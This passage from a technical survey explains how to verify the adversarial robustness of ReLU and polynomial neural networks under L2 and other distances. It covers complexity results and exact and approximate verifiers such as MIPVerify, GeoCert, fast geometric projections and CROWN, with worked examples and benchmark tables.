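This is a convex quadratic program. At x*, some of the inequalities hold with equality. Call these the active constraints, and let A′ and b′ be their rows of A and b. The point x* is then also the nearest point to x̂ on the whole flat surface A′x = b′. Close to x*, that surface lies inside the polytope, so it contains no nearer point there, and for a convex function a local minimum on a flat surface is also the global one. The nearest point on a flat surface solves a linear system:

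x* + A′ᵀμ = x̂,  A′x* = b′

Here μ is a list of unknown multipliers, one per active constraint. The solution of a linear system with rational coefficients is rational. By Cramer's rule, each coordinate of x* is a ratio of two determinants of polynomial length, so x* has a short description. The squared distance from x̂ is also rational, and the checker can compare it with ρ² without taking a square root.

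The adversarial example can therefore serve as its own short proof. The checker runs the network on x* in exact arithmetic and compares the squared distance with ρ². The activation pattern alone can also serve as evidence, as in Wurm's proof, except that the checker solves a quadratic program instead of a linear one. Kozlov, Tarasov and Khachiyan showed in 1979 that convex quadratic programs can be solved in polynomial time.

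In the worked network, with ReLU(x1) and ReLU(x2) on, the misclassified inputs satisfy x1, x2 ≥ 0 and x1 + x2 ≥ 1. Only the last constraint is active at the point nearest the origin, and solving the linear system gives (1/2, 1/2). The distance to this point, 1/√2, is irrational, but its square is 1/2, so we can check robustness by comparing ρ² with 1/2. The network is robust for ρ = 0.7, because 0.49 < 0.5, but not for ρ = 0.71, because 0.5041 > 0.5.

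If ties count as correct, a counterexample needs the rival's score to be strictly higher, but the nearest point of the polytope, x*, may be only a tie. The checker therefore uses a linear program to see whether the rival strictly wins anywhere in the polytope. If it does not, this pattern gives no counterexample. If it does, a small step from x* towards a point where the rival strictly wins also makes the rival win strictly. So a counterexample exists if x* is strictly inside the ball, and none exists if x* is outside. If x* is exactly on the ball's surface, it is the only point of the polytope in the ball, so a counterexample exists only if the rival strictly wins there. This happens in the worked network with ρ² = 1/2, where the ball touches the decision boundary at (1/2, 1/2). The margin there is 0, so the answer depends only on whether ties count as correct. The activation pattern needs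 no strict inequalities, because the on and off formulas agree when a ReLU's input is zero.

The problem is also co-NP-hard. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks*, prove this for networks with one hidden layer and one output, over any set of inputs that contains an open set. This includes a ball under any distance. Multiplying the input of a ReLU network without biases by a positive factor multiplies its output by the same factor, so the network's behaviour on a tiny ball around the origin determines its behaviour everywhere. Together with the argument above, this makes classification robustness under L2 co-NP-complete, just as Wurm proves for L∞.

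Alexandr and colleagues reach a compatible view using geometry. The decision boundary of a ReLU network is flat within each activation region, so finding its nearest point there poses no algebraic difficulty. The computational difficulty comes from the number of regions and how they fit together. An L2 solver handles the same activation patterns as an L∞ solver, but it solves a quadratic program for each one instead of a linear program.

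### Where the difficulty does grow

Standard robustness under L2 is harder to check than classification robustness. With the activation pattern fixed, the output is an affine function of x, so the squared output change ‖N(x) − N(x̂)‖² is a convex quadratic function. A counterexample has to make this change large, so finding one means maximising a convex function, which can have a separate local maximum at each of many corners of the feasible region. Classification robustness led to minimising a convex function, where every local minimum is global.

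The effect is clearest in networks without ReLUs. Wurm proves that all three kinds of robustness can be checked in polynomial time for these networks under L1 and L∞. If L∞ limits the input and L2 limits the output, the task is to maximise the length of Wx over the corners of a box, which is NP-hard. With L2 on both sides, the problem is easy again, because the answer is the spectral norm of W, the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. But the worst input usually has irrational coordinates. For the map from (x1, x2) to (x1 + x2, x2), the spectral norm is (1 + √5)/2, about 1.618, and the coordinates of the worst input are in the ratio 1 to (1 + √5)/2.

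A ReLU network combines the ball with the flat sides of an activation region, so both complications can occur together. The problem may still be in co-NP even if the worst input is irrational, because a rational input close to it may also push the output beyond δ. To prove membership, one would have to show that such a rational input never needs too many digits, and Wurm's paper does not settle this. Lipschitz robustness adds a further problem because its counterexamples satisfy ‖N(x) − N(x̂)‖² > L²‖x − x̂‖², and the difference between the two sides is generally neither convex nor concave.

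Other values of p cause trouble even for classification. Suppose the margin is 1 − x1 − 2x2 and x̂ is the origin. Under L2, the nearest boundary point is (1/5, 2/5). Under L3, which adds up the cubes of the absolute changes, the nearest point has x2 = √2 · x1, so it is about (0.261, 0.369) and irrational. A radius ρ is safe exactly when

√1 + √8 < (1/ρ)^(3/2)

With n inputs, the left-hand side has n square roots. Their sum may agree with a given number to a great many digits before the two differ, and nobody has proved that polynomially many digits are always enough to compare them. Schaefer and colleagues list this sum-of-square-roots problem among those that belong to ∃R but are not known to belong to NP, though they add that many researchers expect it to have a polynomial-time algorithm. For a verifier, the difficulty matters only when ρ is extremely close to the true robust radius, so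 it is mainly a theoretical concern.

Polynomial activations make the problem harder. A network that squares its inputs can also multiply them, since yz = ((y + z)² − (y − z)²)/4, and with multiplication and addition it can evaluate any system of polynomials. If ties count as misclassifications, finding an adversarial example can then be as hard as any problem in ∃R, even when the allowed inputs form a box. Sigmoid activations, which use the exponential function, may be harder still. Wurm points out that the output of such a network need not be an algebraic number, and that deciding robustness might then be as hard as a problem about real exponentials that nobody has shown to be decidable.

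### General solvers for non-linear arithmetic

Cylindrical algebraic decomposition can determine whether any given system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. It divides the space into cells on which each polynomial's sign is constant, then tests one point per cell. It finds the cells by eliminating one variable at a time until only one remains.

For one activation pattern of the worked network, the relevant curves are the circle x1² + x2² = ρ² and the line x1 + x2 = 1. When ρ = 0.6, substituting x2 = 1 − x1 into the circle's equation gives 2x1² − 2x1 + 0.64 = 0, which has no real solution, so the line and the circle never cross. At x1 = 0.3, the top of the circle is at x2 = 0.52 and the line is at x2 = 0.7. The line therefore stays above the disc everywhere, and there is no adversarial example. When ρ = 0.8, the curves cross at x1 = 0.235 and x1 = 0.765. The point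 (0.5, 0.5) lies on the line between these crossings and inside the disc, so it is an adversarial example.

This method is too slow for images. Removing a variable creates new polynomials of higher degree, and the worst-case running time grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables. For example, 2^(2ⁿ) exceeds 10³⁰⁸ at n = 10.

A δ-complete solver, such as dReal, gives up some precision instead. It either proves that the constraints have no solution or reports that they have one when each constraint is loosened by a small tolerance δ (unrelated to the output distance in standard robustness). The solver divides the allowed inputs into small boxes, bounds every constraint over each box, and discards boxes where some constraint cannot hold. This also works for sigmoids and trigonometric functions.

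A "no solution" answer is a valid robustness proof, but a report of a possible solution is ambiguous when the ball ends close to the decision boundary. For the worked network with ρ = 0.7, a tolerance of 0.02 loosens the ball constraint to x1² + x2² ≤ 0.51, which admits (0.5, 0.5), so the solver may report a possible adversarial example although none exists. A tolerance of 0.001 avoids this. The main obstacle is the number of boxes, since halving the range of each of 784 pixels once already gives about 10²³⁶ boxes. Solvers are designed to split only where it helps, but this is not guaranteed to prevent such growth.

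### Polynomial networks

Networks with polynomial activations can have curved decision boundaries, so finding the nearest boundary point can mean solving a non-linear system. Alexandr and colleagues measure the difficulty by the number of critical points, where the line from x̂ meets the boundary at a right angle. The nearest point is one of these if the boundary is smooth there. The count, called the Euclidean distance degree, includes points with complex coordinates because the total is then the same for almost every x̂.

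For example, if the margin is 1 − x1² − 4x2², the boundary is an ellipse. On this boundary, the critical points of the distance from the origin are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1/2) and (0, −1/2). The last two are nearest, so the robust radius is 1/2.

For a network with one hidden layer and activation z^d, let m be the number of inputs or the number of hidden neurons, whichever is smaller. With typical weights, the number of critical points is

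d · (1 + (d − 1) + (d − 1)² + … + (d − 1)^(m−1))

For d = 2, the formula gives only 2m critical points. The boundary is then quadratic, and rotating the coordinates reduces the search to one equation in one unknown. For d = 3, the formula gives 3 · (2^m − 1), which roughly doubles with each extra dimension. With 784 inputs and at least as many hidden neurons, a squaring activation gives 1,568 critical points and a cubing activation gives about 3 × 10²³⁶. Depth also increases the count, because the degrees multiply from layer to layer.

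Alexandr and colleagues find the critical points using homotopy continuation. The method starts from an easy polynomial system with known solutions and changes it in small steps into the system of interest, tracking every solution. It then discards the complex solutions and keeps the real one nearest to x̂. They tested it on two-class networks with eight input variables, using 160 test inputs in total. For half of these inputs, they had planted an adversarial example during training, and the method correctly certified none of these 80.

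| Activation | Hidden neurons | Critical points by the formula | Mean time per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| z² | 6 | 12 | 0.04–0.05 s |
| z² | 10 | 16 | 0.03 s |
| z³ | 6 | 189 | 5.4–5.8 s |
| z³ | 10 | 765 | 4.5–4.6 s |

Going from squares to cubes multiplied the running time by about a hundred. However, the wider cubic networks took slightly less time to solve than the narrower ones despite having four times as many critical points, so the number of critical points does not predict the running time on its own. This is possibly because the solver tracks a standard number of paths, many of them unnecessary when the boundary is simpler than a typical cubic surface.

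Most of the tracked solutions are also irrelevant to the answer because they are complex rather than real. For very wide networks with one hidden layer and random weights, Alexandr and colleagues show that the expected number of real critical points grows no faster than d^(n/2) for a fixed number of inputs n, while the total including complex ones grows like dⁿ. The method still has to follow the paths that lead to complex points, because there is no way to know in advance which paths will end at a real one.

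Special structure can lower the number of critical points. For a simplified attention layer whose outputs are cubic polynomials, the same paper finds at most 1,155 critical points with ten inputs, compared with 3,069 for a typical cubic boundary, though an image has far more than ten inputs. The paper also reports that training a small quadratic network with a penalty reduced its count from four to two.

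### Sorting other distances

Wurm's co-NP proofs rely on balls that are semilinear, or flat-sided. Checking whether another distance has such balls is a useful test, but the L2 argument shows that a distance without them can still be manageable.

Wasserstein distance passes the test. It treats an image as a pile of sand on each pixel and measures the least total work needed to turn one image into the other, where both contain the same total amount. Let T_ij be the amount moved from pixel i to pixel j and C_ij the cost per unit. The ball around x̂ consists of all images x for which some T satisfies

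T_ij ≥ 0,  Σ_j T_ij = x̂_i,  Σ_i T_ij = x_j,  Σ_ij C_ij T_ij ≤ ρ

All of these constraints are linear. An MNIST image needs 784² helper variables, about 615,000, although limiting each move to a 5 by 5 neighbourhood cuts this to fewer than 20,000. If the cost is the straight-line distance between pixels, some coefficients are irrational, such as √2 for a diagonal step. Rounding these costs down enlarges the ball slightly, so a proof for the larger ball also holds for the original. The 2-Wasserstein distance uses squared pixel distances, which are whole numbers, and limits the total cost to ρ². Its constraints are also linear, because the pixel positions are constants.

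Ellipsoids fail the test, but they behave like the L2 ball. They have the form (x − x̂)ᵀM(x − x̂) ≤ ρ², where M is a weight matrix that makes the left-hand side convex. They are useful when some input changes matter more than others. The nearest misclassified point again solves a convex quadratic program, whose active constraints give a linear system. If M has rational entries, the co-NP argument applies unchanged.

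Learned perceptual distances compare images by the hidden-layer values that another network, called the feature network, computes from them. Suppose the feature network uses only ReLUs and the distance is the Euclidean length of the change in these values. Fixing the activation patterns of both networks then makes the feature change affine in x and its squared length a convex quadratic, so the co-NP argument still applies. However, the ball need not be convex or even connected, and it can include very different images that have the same features.

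LPIPS, a widely used perceptual distance, first divides the feature vector at each image location by its length. Fixing the activation patterns does not remove these divisions or the square roots used to compute the lengths, so the subproblem is no longer a convex quadratic program. It can still be written as a polynomial system with extra variables, but that system has to be solved with the general solvers, despite their computational demands.

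| Distance | Semilinear ball | Problem to solve once the activation patterns are fixed | Classification robustness of a ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, L∞ | Yes | Linear program | In co-NP |
| Discrete Wasserstein, rational costs | Yes | Linear program with helper variables | In co-NP |
| L2, ellipsoids | No | Convex quadratic program | In co-NP, by the derivation above |
| Euclidean distance between ReLU features | No | Convex quadratic program | In co-NP, by the same derivation |
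| L3 | No | Convex program with irrational solutions | Derivation fails; sums of square roots |
| LPIPS | No | Non-convex polynomial system | Derivation fails |

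## Exact answers by quadratic programming: MIPVerify, GeoCert and geometric projections

Once the activation pattern is fixed, finding the nearest misclassified input under L2 is a convex quadratic program (QP), which is why classification robustness stays in co-NP. A practical verifier also has to choose which patterns to examine, because there are usually too many to try. MIPVerify leaves that choice to a general mixed-integer solver. GeoCert searches outwards from the input, one linear region at a time. Fast geometric projections search the same way but replace each QP with a one-line formula.

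### MIPVerify: distance as the objective

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, introduced MIPVerify, which uses the encoding described earlier, with one binary variable and four inequalities per unstable ReLU. Its check for a fixed radius requires the allowed inputs to form a union of polytopes, which rules out the L2 ball. For L2, Tjeng and colleagues instead search for the nearest misclassified input:

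minimise (x1 − x̂1)² + … + (xn − x̂n)² subject to the network's constraints and a rival class winning

The constraints remain linear but the objective is quadratic, so the problem is a mixed-integer quadratic program. It needs no helper variables, whereas the L∞ version needs one.

The solver first lets every binary variable take any value between 0 and 1 and solves the resulting QP, whose minimum is a lower bound on the distance. It then picks a neuron and creates two nodes of a search tree, one with the neuron on and one with it off, and solves a QP for each. The solver discards a node if its lower bound is at least the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far, and the search ends when no nodes remain. Under L∞ the procedure is the same, but each node is a linear program.

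Take the worked network with x̂ = (0.2, 0.1) and let both inputs range from −1 to 1. In the first relaxation, ReLU(x1) and ReLU(−x1) can sum to 1 for any value of x1, and so can ReLU(x2) and ReLU(−x2) for any value of x2. The relaxed margin at x̂ can then be as low as −1, so the first lower bound on the distance is 0. Fixing the sign of x1 gives bounds of 0 and 0.2, which are still too low to give the exact radius. Fixing both signs gives four QPs with minimum distances of 0.495, 0.636, 0.778 and 0.919. The smallest is the exact radius, and the nearest adversarial example is (0.55, 0.45). A solver that fixes both of an input's neurons when it fixes the input's sign needs seven QPs in total.

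To check a fixed ρ, the solver can stop as soon as its lower bound exceeds ρ or it finds an adversarial example within ρ. It can also minimise the margin with the ball as a quadratic constraint, which commercial solvers accept. This usually makes each node slower, because the simplex method can restart quickly from the previous node's solution but handles only quadratic objectives, not quadratic constraints.

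Using L2 also weakens the bounds l and u on each neuron, which may matter more than the switch from linear to quadratic programs. For one convolutional MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, Tjeng and colleagues checked robustness at an L∞ radius of 0.1 in an average of 3.5 seconds per image. On average, 121 of the ReLUs were unstable, and the solver settled over 95% of the images without branching. When they computed the bounds over all valid images instead of the L∞ ball, the average time spent in the main solver rose from 0.08 to 56 seconds. MIPVerify computes its bounds with interval arithmetic and linear programs, so the natural input set for an L2 problem is the box that encloses the L2 ball. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so once the radius ρ reaches 1, this box contains every valid image and the bounds are as weak as those computed over all valid images.

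Tjeng and colleagues ran L2 searches on small MNIST networks with two or three hidden layers of 20 neurons, and plotted the results without stating the numbers. *Fast Geometric Projections for Local Robustness Certification* (Fromherz, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2020) gives the time for the three-layer network as 100 to 1,000 seconds per solve.

### GeoCert: one region at a time

In *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples*, Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis (2019) prove and use the fact that a ReLU network's linear regions form a polyhedral complex, which means that any two regions that touch share a complete face of both. The squares of a chessboard meet this condition, but the bricks of an ordinary wall don't, because the long side of one brick touches two others.

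The regions fit together like this because the network is continuous. Each neuron in the first layer divides the input space along a flat surface, called its fold, where the neuron's input is zero. The fold of a neuron in a later layer bends where it crosses an earlier fold but never breaks, so the cuts on the two sides of a shared face line up. Crossing one of a region's flat sides, or facets, therefore leads to exactly one other region. The outer boundary of a union of polytopes has at most as many convex pieces as the polytopes have facets if they form a complex, but it can have exponentially many if the union is arbitrary.

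GeoCert uses a priority queue, a list from which it always takes the entry with the smallest distance:

1. Find the region that contains x̂, cut off at the decision boundary. For each of its facets, solve a QP for the distance from x̂ to the nearest point of that facet, and put the facet in the queue.
2. Remove the nearest facet from the queue. If it is part of the decision boundary, stop and return its distance.
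3. Otherwise, open the region on the other side, unless it is already open, and add its facets to the queue in the same way. Then return to step 2.

In the worked network with x̂ = (0.2, 0.1), the first region is the triangle with x1 ≥ 0, x2 ≥ 0 and x1 + x2 ≤ 1. Its facets lie on the lines x2 = 0, x1 = 0 and x1 + x2 = 1, at distances 0.1, 0.2 and 0.495 from x̂.

| Facet removed from the queue | Distance | Region that opens | New facets and their distances |
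|---|---|---|---|
| x2 = 0, right of the origin | 0.1 | x1 ≥ 0, x2 ≤ 0 | x1 = 0 below the origin, 0.224; x1 − x2 = 1, 0.636 |
| x1 = 0, above the origin | 0.2 | x1 ≤ 0, x2 ≥ 0 | x2 = 0 left of the origin, 0.224; x2 − x1 = 1, 0.778 |
| x1 = 0, below the origin | 0.224 | x1 ≤ 0, x2 ≤ 0 | −x1 − x2 = 1, 0.919 |
| x2 = 0, left of the origin | 0.224 | None, both sides are open | None |
| x1 + x2 = 1 | 0.495 | Search ends | None |

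The distance 0.224 appears twice because the origin is the nearest point on both facets. GeoCert opens all four regions before it returns 0.495, although that distance was in the queue from the start. It cannot stop earlier because a region behind a nearer facet might contain a closer piece of the decision boundary.

The first decision-boundary facet to leave the queue always gives the exact radius, which is the facet's distance d from x̂. The nearest point of this facet is a real boundary point, so the exact radius is at most d. A straight line from x̂ to any misclassified input starts inside the open regions and has to leave them through a facet that is either still in the queue or has just been removed. All of these facets are at least d from x̂, so the misclassified input is too. By the same reasoning, if the run is interrupted, the smallest distance in the queue at that moment is a valid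 certified radius.

Unusually, two neurons switch at each fold of the worked network, because ReLU(x2) turns off exactly where ReLU(−x2) turns on. Jordan and colleagues prove that only one neuron switches at each facet if the weights are in general position, which excludes coincidences like this one. An implementation that relied on this result would flip ReLU(x2) alone and get a pattern with both neurons off, which is possible only on the line x2 = 0. To reach the other side, it has to flip both neurons or pass through this flat region. Such coincidences are unlikely in trained weights.

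A region can have as many facets as the network has ReLUs, so each one may need hundreds of QPs. Any known adversarial example reduces the work, since GeoCert can skip facets that lie farther away than it does. A Lipschitz constant L of the margin also helps. If the margin at a point y is m(y), the decision boundary is at least m(y)/L away from y, so GeoCert can order the facets by the smallest value of

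‖y − x̂‖ + m(y)/L

over the points y of each facet. The worked network has L = √2, which gives 0.636 for x2 = 0, 0.778 for x1 = 0 and 0.495 for the decision boundary. The boundary now comes first, and the search ends without leaving the first region. With several rival classes, this ordering requires one convex program per rival for each facet.

### Radii and times

Jordan and colleagues tested GeoCert on two networks that distinguish handwritten ones from sevens, using 128 images per network. One network has hidden layers of 10, 50 and 10 neurons, and the other has two hidden layers of 20. They compared GeoCert with MIPVerify and with Fast-Lip, which computes a quick lower bound from a Lipschitz constant.

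| Hidden neurons | Distance | Fast-Lip bound | Exact mean radius | GeoCert time | MIPVerify time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | L∞ | 0.136 | 0.191 | 1.3 s | 0.9 s |
| 40 | L∞ | 0.132 | 0.187 | 4.0 s | 0.7 s |
| 70 | L2 | 1.289 | 1.555 | 4.8 s | 4.0 s |
| 40 | L2 | 1.319 | 1.607 | 21.9 s | 5.8 s |

On these networks, MIPVerify took 4 to 8 times as long under L2 as under L∞, and GeoCert took 4 to 5 times as long. The ratios depend on both the time to solve each program and the number of programs, so they do not isolate the time added by a quadratic objective. MIPVerify was faster than GeoCert in every row.

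Jordan and colleagues then gave each tool five minutes per image on a larger network, with three hidden layers of 20 neurons, where neither could finish. GeoCert proved a larger L2 radius than MIPVerify on every image. On the five images they list, GeoCert certified radii between 1.36 and 2.50, compared with 1.0 or 2.0 for MIPVerify. This comparison favours GeoCert, because they only ran MIPVerify at radii of 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and so on, so it could not have certified a radius of 2.2, say, however fast the solver was. If MIPVerify had minimised the distance instead, the smallest lower bound among its unfinished nodes would have been a certified radius when time ran out.

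Exact L2 radii also show how much attacks overestimate the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Jordan and colleagues found that the nearest adversarial examples were on average 31.6% closer than those found by the Carlini–Wagner attack.

### Fast geometric projections

GeoCert spends most of its effort on measuring distances to facets. Fromherz and colleagues measure the distance to the whole hyperplane that contains the facet instead. If the hyperplane is w·x + b = 0, this distance is

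|w·x̂ + b| / ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the Euclidean length of w. Within a region, w is the gradient of the neuron's input with respect to the network's input, so ordinary backpropagation computes it, and a graphics processor can handle many regions at once.

Their method, fast geometric projections (FGP), checks a fixed radius ρ and keeps a queue of regions to visit. In each region, it first checks whether the hyperplane of a decision boundary is within ρ of x̂. If so, FGP finds the point on the hyperplane nearest to x̂ and runs the network on it. If that point is misclassified or tied, it is an adversarial example and FGP returns "not robust". If it is classified correctly, FGP returns "unknown". If no decision boundary is within ρ, FGP adds every neighbouring region whose hyperplane is within ρ to the queue. If the queue runs out, FGP returns "robust".

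FGP's "robust" answers are always correct. If there were an adversarial example inside the ball, the straight line to it from x̂ would also stay inside the ball. Every hyperplane the line crossed would then be within ρ, so FGP would follow the line from region to region. In the region where the line first met the decision boundary, the boundary's hyperplane would also be within ρ, so FGP would have answered "not robust" or "unknown".

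However, FGP is not complete, because a hyperplane can come close to x̂ in a place where it is no longer part of the decision boundary. The worked network shows this if the output weights of ReLU(x2) and ReLU(−x2) are changed from −1 to +1, which makes the margin 1 − |x1| + |x2|. The misclassified inputs then form two wedges with tips at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The nearest misclassified input to x̂ = (0.2, 0.1) is the tip (1, 0), at a distance of 0.806.

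With ρ = 0.6, the network is robust, but FGP has to answer "unknown". In the region x1 ≥ 0, x2 ≤ 0, the decision boundary is on the line x1 + x2 = 1, which is only 0.495 from x̂. The nearest point on that line, (0.55, 0.45), is in a different region and has a margin of 0.9. With ρ = 0.85, the network is not robust, but FGP still answers "unknown" because projecting x̂ onto the hyperplanes within that distance again gives only correctly classified points. GeoCert decides both cases because its QP restricts the nearest point to the actual facet. This problem does not occur on the original worked network because the nearest point on each boundary line always lies on the diamond itself.

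Fromherz and colleagues also tried a version that continues through the queue after an ambiguous boundary, in case a later region contains an adversarial example. This roughly halved the number of "unknown" answers. They note that FGP could fall back on a constraint solver for the remaining cases, which would make it complete but slower.

Their main comparison uses 100 test images per network, with a two-minute limit per image. The L2 radius is 0.1 for the CIFAR-10 network and 0.25 for the others. Each cell below gives the verified accuracy and the median time, except in the last column, which gives an upper bound from PGD attacks.

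| Network | FGP | GeoCert | MIPVerify | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 layers of 20 | 82%, 0.01 s | 77%, 11 s | 54%, 97 s | 84% |
| MNIST, 6 layers of 20 | 74%, 0.17 s | 44%, 79 s | 0%, over 120 s | 85% |
| MNIST, 9 layers of 20 | 42%, 7.4 s | 10%, over 120 s | 0%, over 120 s | 82% |
| MNIST, 3 layers of 40 | 51%, 6.7 s | 16%, over 120 s | 0%, over 120 s | 89% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 20 layers of 100 | 61%, 0.06 s | 37%, over 120 s | 0%, over 120 s | 66% |
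| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 27%, 0.06 s | Not supported | 0%, over 120 s | 27% |

FGP proved the most on every network and returned "unknown" for at most 7 of the 100 images in each row. It ran on a graphics processor, which accounts for some of its speed. MIPVerify did much worse here than in the experiments by Jordan and colleagues, where it beat GeoCert. The networks in those experiments had only two classes and sparse weights, while the MNIST networks in this table have ten classes and were trained adversarially. The ranking of the two exact methods therefore seems to depend on the network.

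The last two networks in the table were much easier to verify because of how Fromherz and colleagues trained them. For the Fashion-MNIST network, they used a penalty that pushes both folds and decision boundaries away from the training images. For the CIFAR-10 network, they used a penalty that encourages ReLUs to stay on or off throughout a small neighbourhood. FGP settled all 100 images on the CIFAR-10 network, which has 6,244 ReLUs, but the training left the network inaccurate. Of the 86 images FGP proved robust, the network classified only 27 correctly.

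### How many regions a ball meets

In the MNIST rows with layers of 20 neurons, going from three layers to nine hardly changes the upper bound, but it lowers FGP's verified accuracy from 82% to 42% and GeoCert's from 77% to 10%. Most of the missing proofs are timeouts, because the ball intersects too many regions. The mixed-integer solver can rule out many regions with one relaxation instead of visiting each, but where its relaxations are weak, it also has to branch down to single activation patterns.

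A version of the worked network with 20 inputs makes the growth easy to count. Let the margin be 1 − |x1| − … − |x20| and let every coordinate of x̂ be 0.03. The margin at x̂ is 0.4 and the exact radius is 0.4/√20, about 0.089. The regions correspond to the 2²⁰ possible combinations of signs, a little over a million. Reaching a region where k signs differ from those of x̂ means moving k coordinates to zero, which takes a distance of 0.03·√k. A ball with ρ = 0.05 therefore meets only the regions with at most two changed signs:

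1 + 20 + 190 = 211

With ρ = 0.08 the count is 137,980, and GeoCert would open 263,950 regions to find the exact radius.

FGP does far worse on this example. Each fold is 0.03 from x̂ when measured separately, so with ρ = 0.05 FGP crosses every fold from every region and visits all million or so combinations. Its distance formula does not capture the coupling between coordinates that distinguishes the L2 ball from the box. FGP has an advantage in the experiments because each visit takes little computation, but this advantage would shrink on networks where many folds pass close to the input.

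GeoCert can open far fewer regions on trained networks than in this example. For ten-class MNIST networks, Jordan and colleagues report that it opened an average of 90 regions on a network with 40 hidden neurons and 17 on one with 70. Ordering facets with the Lipschitz term reduced these averages to 27.5 and 9.7. The larger network has only ten neurons in its first layer, which may be why it has fewer regions near the test images. Both networks are small, so these averages cannot be extrapolated to large ones. Lim, Urtasun and Yumer (2020), in *Hierarchical Verification for Adversarial Robustness*, cite bounds showing that the maximum number of regions grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs.

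Lim and colleagues' method, LayerCert, reduces the work by going through the network layer by layer. It starts with the large regions defined by the first layer alone, then divides each one using the second layer, and so on. Its QPs include constraints only from the layers considered so far, while GeoCert's include constraints from every layer. LayerCert also measures the distance to a first-layer fold once per large region, while GeoCert repeats the calculation for each small region along the fold. Lim and colleagues prove that a basic version of LayerCert solves fewer and smaller convex programs than GeoCert when both order their searches by distance. The full version can also discard a whole large region if a quick bound shows that the decision boundary does not pass through it. Fromherz and colleagues put the improvement over GeoCert at up to a factor of ten, but the exponential growth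 remains.

Discarding many regions with one bound is more promising. Branch-and-bound verifiers such as α,β-CROWN do this, splitting neurons only where a linear bound is too weak. In the 20-input example, one inequality proves robustness without examining any region individually. Moving a distance ρ changes |x1| + … + |x20| by at most √20·ρ, so with ρ = 0.05 the margin is at least 0.4 − 0.224 = 0.176 everywhere in the ball.

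## Linear bound propagation under an L2 ball

Linear bound propagation, the core of α,β-CROWN, can prove a whole ball safe with a single inequality. It builds a linear function of the input that does not exceed the margin anywhere in the ball. If the minimum of this function over the ball is positive, the margin is positive throughout the ball.

### Minimising a linear function over a ball

The last step of the method is the easiest, and it works for every distance in this family. To minimise w·x over the ball, write each allowed input as x = x̂ + ρy, where y has length at most 1. Then w·x = w·x̂ + ρ(w·y), and only w·y can vary. Its largest value over the unit ball is, by definition, the dual norm of w, written ‖w‖\*. The ball is symmetric, so the smallest value is −‖w‖\*, and therefore

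min w·x = w·x̂ − ρ‖w‖\*

Under L2, the worst y points in the opposite direction to w, and the dual norm is the Euclidean length of w. Under L∞, the attacker moves every coordinate by the full ρ, so the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights. Under L1, the best attack moves only the coordinate with the largest absolute weight, by the full ρ, so the dual norm is that absolute weight. For w = (3, 4), the attacker can lower w·x by up to 5ρ under L2, 7ρ under L∞ and 4ρ under L1. In general, the dual of the p-norm is the q-norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1.

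The quadratic constraint that stops a linear solver therefore costs this method only a square root.

### Two lines for each ReLU

The margin is not linear, so the method first has to replace each unstable ReLU with something linear. Suppose the neuron's input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0. Its output h then satisfies

h ≥ 0,  h ≥ z,  h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

These inequalities describe a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). A mixed-integer solver starts from the same relaxation.

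Bound propagation keeps one line above the ReLU and one below it. The upper line is the triangle's long edge, and the lower line is h = αz, which is valid for any slope α from 0 to 1.

Fast-Lin, introduced in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, sets α = u/(u − l), which makes the two lines parallel. The upper and lower bounds then share most of their computation. CROWN, introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018), sets α to 1 if u ≥ |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. CROWN also handles sigmoids and other smooth activations, using tangents and chords of the curve as the two lines.

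### The backward pass

With two lines for every neuron, the method works backwards from the margin to the input:

1. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
2. Replace each output with a line in that neuron's input. Use the lower line if the output's weight is positive and the upper line if it is negative, so that the result never exceeds the margin.
3. Use the layer's weights and biases to express those neuron inputs in terms of the previous layer's outputs. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only x remains.
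4. Minimise the resulting linear function with the dual-norm formula.

The lines depend on l and u, so the method first computes these by running the same procedure on each hidden neuron as if it were the output, starting with the first layer. For m layers of n neurons, CROWN's running time grows as m²n³. In 2018, Zhang and colleagues certified networks with over 10,000 neurons in about a minute per image on one processor core.

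Chiu and colleagues give a small example with two hidden layers. The first layer computes p = ReLU(x1) and q = ReLU(x2), the second computes r = ReLU(p − q) and s = ReLU(q − p), and the output is −r − s. The allowed inputs form an L2 ball of radius 1 around (1, 1), so neither input can be negative and both ReLUs in the first layer are always active.

For simplicity, Chiu and colleagues bound the hidden values with interval arithmetic. Since p and q each lie between 0 and 2, p − q lies between −2 and 2. The upper lines are then r ≤ (p − q)/2 + 1 and s ≤ (q − p)/2 + 1. When the backward pass adds them, p and q cancel, and the output is at least −2. The dual-norm formula gives a narrower range for p − q, from −√2 to √2, because p − q equals x1 − x2 here. With this range, the backward pass gives a lower bound of −√2, which is the exact minimum. Much of the method's accuracy under L2 can therefore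 depend on how it computes the hidden ranges.

### What α-CROWN optimises

Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so α-CROWN treats the slopes as variables and uses gradient steps to make the final bound as large as possible. It moves any slope that leaves this range back into it. The search can stop at any time and still give a valid bound. Chiu and colleagues ran it for 300 steps.

The slopes matter for the variant of the worked network with margin 1 − |x1| + |x2|. With x̂ = (0.2, 0.1) and ρ = 0.6, fast geometric projections had to answer "unknown" for this network although it is robust. Here the two neurons that make up |x1| have negative weights, so they use their upper lines, which add up to 0.6 + (x1 − 0.2)/3. The two neurons that make up |x2| have positive weights and use lower lines with slopes α1 and α2, which add up to (α1 − α2)·x2. Writing s for α1 − α2, the dual-norm formula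 gives a lower bound on the margin of

0.4 + 0.1s − 0.6·√(1/9 + s²)

| Method | α1, α2 | s | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN | 1, 0 | 1 | −0.132 |
| Fast-Lin | 7/12, 5/12 | 1/6 | 0.193 |
| α-CROWN | Any pair with the best difference | 0.056 | 0.203 |
| Exact minimum | | | 0.208 |

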